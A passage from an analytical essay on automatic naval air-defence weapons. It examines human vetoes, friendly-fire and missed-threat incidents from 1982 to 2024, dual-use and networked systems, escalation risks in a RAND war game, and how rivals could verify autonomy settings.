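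Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be less watchful when a weapon is more reliable. Frequent false alarms, however, can also be a problem. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a 2021 study of sonar mine detection, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues note that designers tolerate false alarms to avoid missing targets, but that many false alarms may make operators trust and use the system less.

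### When a veto helps and when it sinks the ship

The main reply to Bode and Watts is that more human control may get a ship sunk. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work worse, and gives ships' self-defence as an example. Human restraint can also be deadly. In 1987 the crew of the American frigate *Stark* observed an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. After 2003, stricter rules required Patriot crews to get specific permission from Air Force controllers before each engagement. Hawley says that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

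A simple calculation shows when a veto is worth having. Let *e* be the share of contacts classified as hostile that are in fact harmless, *c* the share of those mistakes that the operator catches, and *v* the share of real threats that the operator wrongly vetoes. For each contact classified as hostile, the operator on average prevents

*e* × *c* wrong shots and blocks (1 − *e*) × *v* right ones.

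Suppose that an operator catches half of the system's mistakes and wrongly vetoes one real threat in 20. In a missile attack, perhaps only 1 per cent of the hostile classifications are mistakes, so the operator blocks about ten justified shots for every wrong one prevented. On a quiet day near an airport, perhaps 90 per cent are mistakes, and the same operator prevents 90 wrong shots for every justified one blocked. These numbers are invented, but across a wide range of values the veto is most valuable when attacks are rare. The crew also has the most time to use it then.

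Bode and Watts are right that a veto during a saturation attack is a poor safeguard, and a rule that relies on it is weak. But people may still control the gun through earlier decisions. On American Aegis ships, captains decide in advance when to activate automatic fire and against what. Bode and Watts doubt that such decisions can replace judgement at the moment of firing, because restrictions on use can fail. The disagreement is about whether earlier decisions count as control. The ICRC thinks they can, if the area, time and targets are narrow enough.

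### Training and better displays

Others reply that operators who have lost their judgement can regain it. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea", and Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. The best evidence for their position comes from the Army, where researchers tried to test better training for Patriot crews after the 2003 accidents. The tests did not go as planned and training changed little, which shows how hard it is to get an army to change its training, but not that better training would fail.

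Aegis crews are a more hopeful example because they write and test their own rules for automatic fire, which gives them much of the understanding that Patriot crews lacked.

Displays can also help. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says that its infrared camera lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, while radar shows only that something is flying. The infrared sensor on newer Phalanx guns has a similar use, but only when targets are slow enough for someone to study the picture. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that designers often determine whether operators can understand and question a system's output, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once the system is in use.

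Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand the system, know the situation and can scrutinise its targeting decisions. Requiring scrutiny of every shot would forbid automatic fire at supersonic missiles. A narrower rule would apply the conditions when the crew activates automatic mode. The captain would need to know the target profile and its known weaknesses, have information from outside the weapon's own sensors, and switch to manual fire once the attack is over. An exemption for local defence that included these duties would answer much of the criticism, though inspectors would find it much harder to check whether crews know when to switch a gun off than to check whether it has an off switch.

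## What accidents and combat show about the risks of ship defences

Supporters of the local-defence category cite a long record of safe use, but Bode and Watts dispute how safe it was. Investigators and journalists have described about a dozen cases since 1982 in which a defensive weapon hit the wrong target or went unused before a missile struck the ship. Automatic guns firing without a person's order caused only a few of these cases. In the deadliest case, the crew misread accurate data on its screens.

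### Close-in guns that hit the wrong thing

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate *Jarrett* was escorting the battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that lure radar-guided missiles away from a ship. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit *Missouri* and one went through a thin bulkhead, without injuring anyone, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*.

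Accounts differ on when the burst occurred. The Pentagon places it during a real attack, in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, from the defence news site The War Zone, places it that afternoon, when another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and reported a likely missile. In that account, a human false alarm led to the chaff, which led to the burst. According to the US Department of Defense's *DU Use in the Gulf War*, it was the only time Phalanx fired "in anger" during the war.

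The Pentagon says the gun malfunctioned but gives no cause. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a gun with sensible speed limits should not have fired at it. *Jarrett* was two to three miles from *Missouri*, so the shells travelled at least twice the gun's effective range. The gun can therefore endanger neighbouring ships across more than four times the area in which it can reliably hit a missile.

Phalanx has killed people in exercises. In 1983 the American frigate *Antrim* hit a target drone at close range, but the wreckage skipped off the water into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. In 1989 the cargo ship *El Paso* shot down another drone. By the usual account, the gun fired again at the falling drone, apparently because its computer failed to register the target as destroyed, and the rounds hit the bridge of the nearby *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer.

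In June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 attack jet in an exercise west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a practice target, and the gun locked on to the jet instead. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from *Yugiri* picked them up. Officials first suspected a mechanical fault, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Japanese investigators then concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before confirming the jet's position, and that the captain had missed the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

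Officials disagreed about how far the target was behind the jet. An American account put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have trailed it by roughly 25 seconds at the first distance and about half a second at the second. If the cable was long, the officer had time to wait, but if it was short, no order to fire could have been timed reliably to hit only the target, and the mistake was in planning the exercise. In either case, a person gave permission to fire, but the gun determined which object it would hit.

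The land-based relative of Phalanx seems to have done better. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports that a speaker at an expert meeting that year said nobody had reported a "collateral-damage" incident in 11 years of using it to defend bases. This is weak evidence of safety because it comes from a presentation on the weapon's strengths. Still, the weapon has several safeguards. Its computer receives updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and it fires only within set zones. Commanders activate it for limited periods, and its shells destroy themselves if they miss. Each of these measures addresses a weakness of the early naval guns, which had no such data on nearby aircraft and fired solid shells.

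### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain fired the missiles himself by turning a key. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes.

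*Vincennes* had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. An operator then received a momentary identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield and it did not follow the airliner automatically. A sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

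The captain, Will Rogers, had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker. Over the next minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and the large shared screens could not display altitude. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about nine nautical miles away. It was at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, when the missiles hit it.

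The American officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He believed the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, because it had left a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Crist's view implies that a better display might have saved the airliner, while Crowe's implies that the fault lay in criteria that an ordinary airliner could meet, much like a badly drawn target profile.

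The case doesn't show that more automation would have been worse, because the outcome would have depended on the firing rule. The Aegis radar data correctly showed the airliner climbing, so a rule to fire only at descending aircraft would not have fired on it. A rule based on the criteria Crowe listed would have fired, perhaps sooner, because there would have been no hesitation at 20 nautical miles.

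Warnings were an unreliable safeguard. American ships broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and four on the international one. In June 1988 another American ship, *Halyburton*, warned off a British Airways flight, whose pilots turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. At least 1,775 commercial flights over the Gulf passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. At that rate, an air defence system that mistook one such flight in 100,000 for an attacker would make about one mistake a year.

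### Patriot in 2003

The land-based Patriot system is a useful comparison because it was the computer that misidentified friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a third allied jet, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

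The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that its crew could not see. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) also reports that the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and that its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

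If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. US Central Command found no negligence and said that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (US Department of Defense, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the faulty transponder. Its account is more convincing because it also explains why a single broken transponder was enough to get the aircraft shot down.

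A military investigation blamed operators at both batteries involved in the F/A-18's loss, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the 2003 incidents and concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also wrote that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. A tighter target profile and a working data link might have prevented the Tornado's loss without changing who fired the missile.

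### Friendly aircraft in the Red Sea

Twenty-one years later, an American cruiser with far more information made a similar mistake. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and the ships around it. After Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones and cruise missiles at the group, the *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier.

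The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a radio circuit, yet the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

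Investigators found that *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Not every unit had received the air defence plan, and people aboard *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

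Equipment faults made these failures more dangerous. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours that evening. The system that identifies friendly aircraft was also faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The missing reply therefore seemed to be evidence about the jet, when it resulted from a fault in the ship's own equipment. As with the Tornado, people were relying on a safeguard without knowing it had failed.

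The Navy nonetheless held the captain responsible and relieved him of command. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Replacing him could not fix the software fault in identification, which the Navy later found affected many ships besides cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

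In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* had fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in the same region. The missiles did not reach it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to a report carried by Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site. German officials said the crew had asked allies about the drone and nobody had identified it as theirs. If so, the crew took a sensible precaution but received a wrong answer.

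Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, whose crews ejected. Those defences were on land. The Navy took almost a year to publish the *Gettysburg* findings, so detailed accounts of how ships' defences performed in this war may not appear for some time.

### Ships that did not fire in time

Three ships lost a total of 61 people because their defences were absent, inactive or late. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine jet hit the British destroyer *Sheffield* with an Exocet missile and killed 20 people. The ship had no close-in gun, and its crew fired neither missiles nor chaff. A British board of inquiry found that the officer in charge of air defence had left the operations room and that the ship's satellite transmissions had interfered with the equipment that should have detected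 the jet's radar. A close-in gun in automatic mode could have compensated for the officer's absence, and the Royal Navy began fitting Phalanx guns that year.

The American frigate *Stark* had a Phalanx gun when two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi jet killed 37 of its sailors in May 1987. Captain Glenn Brindel said he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). The *Yugiri* accident later showed that this fear was reasonable. But industry sources disputed his reason, and others said the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*).

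The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* states that the crew put the gun in standby mode only about a minute before the first missile hit. A lookout's report of an incoming missile did not reach the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. The second missile followed 20 to 30 seconds after the first. Even automatic mode might not have been enough, because the gun was at the stern and the superstructure blocked part of its view forward, so the ship may also have needed to turn.

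On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired a Chinese-designed C-802 missile at the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Lebanon and killed four sailors. *Hanit* carried a Phalanx gun and interceptor missiles, but the crew had not activated its automatic defences. Israeli commanders did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile, and Israeli aircraft were flying nearby.

Efforts to prevent missed threats can lead to mistaken shots, and vice versa. After the attack on *Stark*, which killed 37 people, the US Navy revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to be shot at before responding, according to Admiral Crowe's review of the *Vincennes* case. *Vincennes* shot down an airliner the following year. The new rules were reasonable, but they also made it easier to shoot at an unidentified aircraft. A navy that adjusts its defences after each disaster may therefore only exchange one kind of error for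 the other, whereas better identification reduces both.

### Interceptions in the Red Sea since 2023

For decades, ships' missile defences had almost no combat record. Before October 2016, the only confirmed interception of an anti-ship missile in combat was by *Gloucester* in 1991, according to *Modern Naval Battles* (2018), published on the naval history blog Influence of History. Houthi attacks have since tested these defences far more. On 19 October 2023 the American destroyer *Carney* shot down more than a dozen drones and several cruise missiles over about ten hours. By December 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation, as described by Air Force Times.

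In January 2025 the Navy gave a count of the ammunition its ships had used in the campaign:

| Weapon | Number fired |
|---|---|
| SM-2 missiles | 120 |
| SM-6 missiles | 80 |
| Five-inch gun shells | 160 |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles | 20 |

These figures are for shots fired, so they exceed the number of targets destroyed. They show that crews relied mainly on long-range missiles and that the automatic gun, which is central to the argument for local defence, played a small part. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, the first reported use of the gun in the campaign. Public accounts do not make clear whether the gun was in automatic mode, but a subsonic missile at that distance is only five or six seconds from the ship.

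No Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship in those 200 attacks. If every attack had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. The true chance of success was therefore probably below 1.5 per cent. This calculation treats slow drones and ballistic missiles alike and counts attacks that would have missed anyway, so it is a better measure of the Houthis' results than of the quality of the defences. It also cannot be used to predict how the defences would perform against 100 good missiles fired at once.

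In the same campaign, the Navy's own missiles destroyed one of its jets and nearly destroyed another. The ship that fired was using long-range missiles to protect a carrier, rather than a gun to protect itself. These incidents do not make the defences unjustified, since a single hit on a destroyer could have killed dozens of sailors.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Who or what chose the target | Main cause | Deaths |
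|---|---|---|---|
| *Antrim*, 1983 | Crew, in an exercise | Wreckage from a correct hit | 1 |
| *El Paso*, 1989 | Gun, after the first hit | Automatic firing | 1 |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Gun | Automatic firing | 0 |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Gun, after an officer's order | Order given too early | 0 |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Captain | Human misreading | 290 |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews, relying on the system | Misidentification and poor coordination | 3 |
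| *Hessen*, 2024 | Crew | Poor coordination | 0 |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Captain | Poor coordination and faulty equipment | 0 |
| *Sheffield*, 1982 | Nobody fired | Crew not ready | 20 |
| *Stark*, 1987 | Nobody fired | Late and poorly relayed warnings | 37 |
| *Hanit*, 2006 | Nobody fired | Defences not activated | 4 |

Automatic firing by a ship's gun is the main cause in only two cases, which together involved one death. This supports the claim that close-in guns are less dangerous than larger air defence systems. The gun's short range and small magazine limit the damage it can do, even when it fires at something harmless. *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* used missiles that could reach aircraft many kilometres away.

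The table does not show that automatic decisions are safer than human ones, because crews rarely use automatic mode and it has had fewer chances to go wrong. Averages also mean little because most of the deaths came from one case, *Vincennes*. Mistaken shots and wreckage killed almost five times as many people as the 61 killed on ships that did not fire in time, but only five if *Vincennes* is excluded.

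The cases also don't fit the labels perfectly. On *Vincennes*, the system's displays made a human error easier, and on *Gettysburg*, a technical fault kept the crew from knowing that the jets were friendly.

### What is missing from the record

Nobody has published how often crews use automatic mode, so nobody outside the navies can calculate an accident rate. If 900 Phalanx guns each spent one hour a year in automatic mode near other ships or aircraft for 30 years, the two automatic-firing cases would mean one accident per 13,500 hours. If each gun spent an hour a day in that mode, the rate would be one per 4.9 million hours. The two accidents are therefore consistent with either a fairly dangerous weapon or a very safe one.

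A better measure than hours would be the number of harmless aircraft and boats that came within range while the gun was active, because the risk depends on the traffic nearby. Navies would have to extract that number from their ships' recordings.

Secrecy also distorts the sample of known incidents. A navy cannot easily hide a lost jet, but it may never report a burst that fell into empty water. The *Gettysburg* report leaves out the names of those responsible and any punishments. Some of its findings were public before the Navy released it, because squadron members' accounts had reached social media. Aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

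The largest gap in the comparison is the lack of a similar collection of investigations for mobile weapons that search for their own targets. The US Navy never fired its Tomahawk anti-ship missile in combat, and reports about Libya and Russia's V2U drone do not establish that the weapons chose targets without a person. The closest evidence comes from ordinary homing missiles. On the night it attacked *Hanit*, Hezbollah fired another missile that reportedly hit a merchant ship. In 1982, Exocets that Argentine pilots launched at British warships hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* instead and killed 12 people.

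Both cases show that a seeker can hit a ship its user did not intend, but neither missile searched for hours without a known target, so the cases cannot be used to estimate an accident rate for weapons that search this way. Errors by such weapons are also harder to discover. *Jarrett*'s crew could see the damaged battleship and compare accounts with its sailors the same day, while a navy that launches a drone at an area 200 kilometres away may learn only that the drone did not come back.

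## Whether defence stays local, and what happens when automated forces meet

Short-range naval guns have a favourable accident record, but it justifies a lenient rule only for weapons like them. Localised defence is defined by its purpose, type of target, area, period of activity and supervision. Navies own or are building weapons that don't meet one or more of these criteria, although governments still describe them as defensive.

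### Weapons with two uses

The US Navy built the SM-6 missile to shoot down aircraft and missiles, but it can also sink ships. In a January 2016 test, a destroyer used one to sink the decommissioned frigate *Reuben James*. When used against ships, the missile no longer has a defensive purpose and is no longer limited to a narrow type of target. Even in its original role it was not confined to a local area, since its reported range is at least 240 kilometres.

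The second use matters little if a person chooses the ship, because the shot is then semi-autonomous. It becomes a problem if a rule approves a missile or launcher for every use instead of a particular one. An Aegis crew can keep the two uses apart with a doctrine statement that allows automatic fire only at cruise missiles, but other countries can see the launcher and not the doctrine statement. In April 2024 the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which fires both the SM-6 and the Tomahawk land-attack missile, to the Philippines, and China objected that it threatened the region.

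Phalanx changes less when its crew sets it to fire at boats. Its reach and its operator stay the same, but its targets now have people aboard. The operator also has time to look at a boat and decide, because a boat at 40 knots needs about 72 seconds to cross the gun's effective range, while a subsonic missile needs five. Ten boats attacking together would leave about seven seconds for each. That would restore the case for automatic fire, which would also endanger any harmless boat nearby.

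### Firing on another ship's data

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability lets ships and aircraft share radar measurements, so one ship can fire at a target that only another ship or aircraft has detected. In September 2016 an F-35 fighter sent data on a target drone to a test site in New Mexico that stands in for a ship, and the site destroyed the drone with an SM-6 missile.

Sharing data can strengthen human control, because a crew that learns of a missile minutes earlier has time to think. It also enlarges the area in which the ship might fire. A ship's own radar detects a sea-skimming missile at about 28 kilometres, while an aircraft flying at 3,000 metres detects one at about 235 kilometres, which makes the area about 70 times larger. The crew cannot check most of that area with the ship's own sensors. Links can also fail, as the one that shares aircraft positions had on the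 night the *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet.

If a networked launcher has no crew, there is also nobody on site to disable it by hand. Breaking Defense notes that letting such a launcher fire without a link could save lives if an enemy jammed American networks just before a missile attack. But an enemy who can jam a network can also feed it false tracks. A rule could restrict a weapon that loses its link to firing at missiles that its own sensors detect heading for a crewed ship or base. This would limit automatic fire to local defence when the network failed.

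### Armed boats off a hostile coast

A growing number of states are developing uncrewed vessels for military use, according to UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025). In its 2015 paper, UNIDIR expected navies to want surveillance craft that could defend themselves. The Pentagon's 2023 exemption makes weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles easier to approve.

So far, the uncrewed craft that opponents have encountered have mostly been unarmed. In August and September 2022, Iranian ships seized American Saildrone surveillance boats in the Gulf and the Red Sea and returned them within a day. If the boats had carried guns and had standing permission to protect themselves, they might have shot the Iranian sailors who attached a tow line. An armed boat on such a mission is barely defensive in purpose, operates in the opponent's waters, and depends on a radio link for supervision.

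The law does little to settle such encounters. Warships are immune from seizure on the high seas, but states and scholars disagree on whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. According to CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, such gaps let states use uncrewed vessels for harassment with few legal consequences, and fighting could break out if one side misjudges how the other will respond.

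### Striking the launcher first

From January 2024, US forces repeatedly destroyed Houthi missiles on the ground in Yemen as crews prepared to launch them, and described the strikes as self-defence. The military case for such strikes is strong. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, destroying a lorry loaded with three missiles saves six interceptors and removes the risk that one of them gets through.

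Launch crews hide their lorries and expose them only briefly, so the best weapon against them may be one that is already overhead. A drone could circle over a coast and dive on any launcher it recognised. It would be a mobile autonomous strike weapon, even though its owner could truthfully call it defensive. It would search a large area for hours, perhaps without a communications link, for a target that a sensor could mistake for an ordinary lorry. Of the five features, it would keep only the purpose. The Pentagon's exemption covers weapons that intercept attacks, and a missile still on its launcher is hardly an attack, but a determined government could stretch the word "defence" to cover such a drone.

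### Jervis on offence and defence

A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in reply. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of it in 1978. He argued that the dilemma nearly disappears if the weapons that protect a state cannot also attack others. Peaceful states could then recognise one another, notice an aggressor's preparations in time, and agree to ban weapons useful for attack.

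Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars looked for a distinction between offensive and defensive weapons and mostly failed to find one. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis was less pessimistic. He counted a weapon as purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Forts and fixed guns meet this test. Weapons with limited mobility are ambiguous, and Jervis found naval forces particularly hard to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the missiles that covered its troops.

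A ship's gun does well on this test because its range is short, but the ship can carry it to an enemy's coast, much as Egypt's missiles covered an advance. A good defence can also make attack more attractive by weakening the enemy's response. Jervis cites the German foreign minister's 1936 remark that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to think differently about their foreign policies.

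Naval missile warfare makes the effect easy to calculate. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and tactician, modelled a salvo as

Δ*B* = (*αA* − *βB*) / *w*

Here *A* ships each fire *α* accurate missiles at *B* ships, each of which can stop *β* of them. It takes *w* hits to put a ship out of action, and Δ*B* is the number of ships lost. Suppose two fleets of ten ships face each other, and each ship fires four missiles, can stop three and is put out of action by two hits. The fleet that shoots first sends 40 missiles, of which ten get through and disable five ships. The five survivors fire 20 missiles in return, but the first fleet can stop 30, so it loses no ships.

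Strong defences calm a crisis when both sides have them. If every ship on both sides could stop four missiles, the first salvo would achieve nothing and neither side would need to hurry. If only one fleet improved its defences, it might attack because it would no longer fear the reply. A networked missile defence is much more likely to worry a rival than a close-in gun, because it adds a lot to *β* for a whole fleet, while the gun adds a little for the ship that carries it.

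Navies have an incentive to shoot first. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, the former submarine commander Thomas Shugart writes that victory at sea in the missile age has tended to go to the side that attacks effectively first. He adds that Chinese doctrine favours sudden attacks on an enemy's command systems. A crisis that began with an accident could therefore escalate faster than earlier crises.

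### When automated forces react to each other

Scharre has warned since at least 2018 of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, in part because trading programs were reacting to one another's sales. An automatic five-second halt in one futures market gave buyers time to return. Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can stop trading in a share whose price moves too fast, but that battlefields have no such circuit breaker. He repeated the worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, saying that competition pushes each side to go faster to keep up.

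An exchange of fire might begin when one side's patrol drone locks its radar on to the other side's. The second drone's software treats the lock as preparation to fire and launches a missile. A ship on the first side shoots the missile down, and a networked launcher ashore fires at the drone that sent it. Every program works as its designers intended, but neither navy has tested its software against the other's, because both keep it secret.

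Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on *r*, the average number of further shots that each shot provokes. If *r* is 0.8, one shot leads to about 1/(1 − *r*), or five, in all, and the exchange dies out however fast it runs. If *r* is 1.5, the exchange grows until the forces run out of missiles or targets. The fifteenth round of replies would involve about 440 shots. At two seconds a round, that takes half a minute, which is less time than an officer needs to work out what is happening.

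A gun that destroys an incoming missile has an *r* close to zero, because it hits nothing that the other side would avenge. Automatic fire at aircraft, boats or drones has a higher *r*, and automatic strikes on launchers have the highest. So the more a defensive system fires at targets other than munitions, the more of this risk it carries. Even tracking by radar can provoke an attack, as in 2003, when an allied jet bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

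Interceptions can also end an exchange. In April 2024 Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles, and Israel's reply was small, which fits the view that defence calms a crisis. Fourteen months later, Israel attacked Iran with largely the same defences in place. That attack fits Jervis's warning, although Israel had many other reasons for it.

Experts disagree in the same way about uncrewed weapons generally. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, some argue that these weapons do not escalate conflicts because they keep personnel out of danger, while others think they make unintended escalation more likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because it would have killed people over the loss of a machine. But a government that expects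 such restraint may be more willing to shoot at machines.

### The RAND war game

That happened in a war game that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2020. Its players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asian crisis, and all sides had large numbers of AI-equipped and uncrewed systems. Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

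In a wargame, Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this move. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States replied by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties, and declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

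RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Escalation seemed least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, though this left the initiative to China. It seemed most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side.

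Fukuda's account supports the finding about misunderstanding better than the one about speed. People chose to sink the submarine after losing only machines, and the moves before that were slow enough for people to discuss. The one purely defensive use of full autonomy provoked nothing. RAND called the study exploratory. It was a single game with no comparison group, so it cannot show that the same players would have behaved differently without AI.

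CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a better-controlled test, a randomised trial of crisis simulations run in early 2023. Varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But the players were choosing among diplomacy, economic pressure and force, so the trial did not test an automatic exchange of fire. A September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks calls for war games that researchers design as experiments and run many times, to "move beyond anecdote". A flash war is plausible, but how often one would occur will remain unknown until someone runs such games for ships and drones.

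Fear of escalation may make governments cautious anyway. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects it to limit American use of autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. If that is right, officials consider smart mines less provocative than weapons that search for targets, although the mines are also autonomous and much harder to call off.

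### What a rival can check

RAND's players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. At sea, an opponent would have to take such a signal on trust, because nobody outside a ship can see which mode its weapons are in. According to Shugart's CNAS report, observers can often see where an uncrewed vessel is, how it moves, what markings it carries and whether it is armed, but they cannot readily tell whether a person or a program is steering it, or under what conditions it will shoot. An inspection would not help for long, since the owner could change the software the next day.

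For example, Russia complained for years that Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence site in Romania, used a type of launcher that also fires Tomahawk missiles from ships. Washington replied that the site lacked the software and equipment to fire them, which Russia could not confirm. In January 2022 Washington offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that no Tomahawks were there. Inspectors can check a launch tube for missiles more easily than they can establish what a program will do.

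In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each engagement and give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would reveal any later change. Investigators could use the record afterwards to establish whether an operator had approved a disputed shot, but a captain could not use it during a crisis to find out which mode an opposing ship was in.

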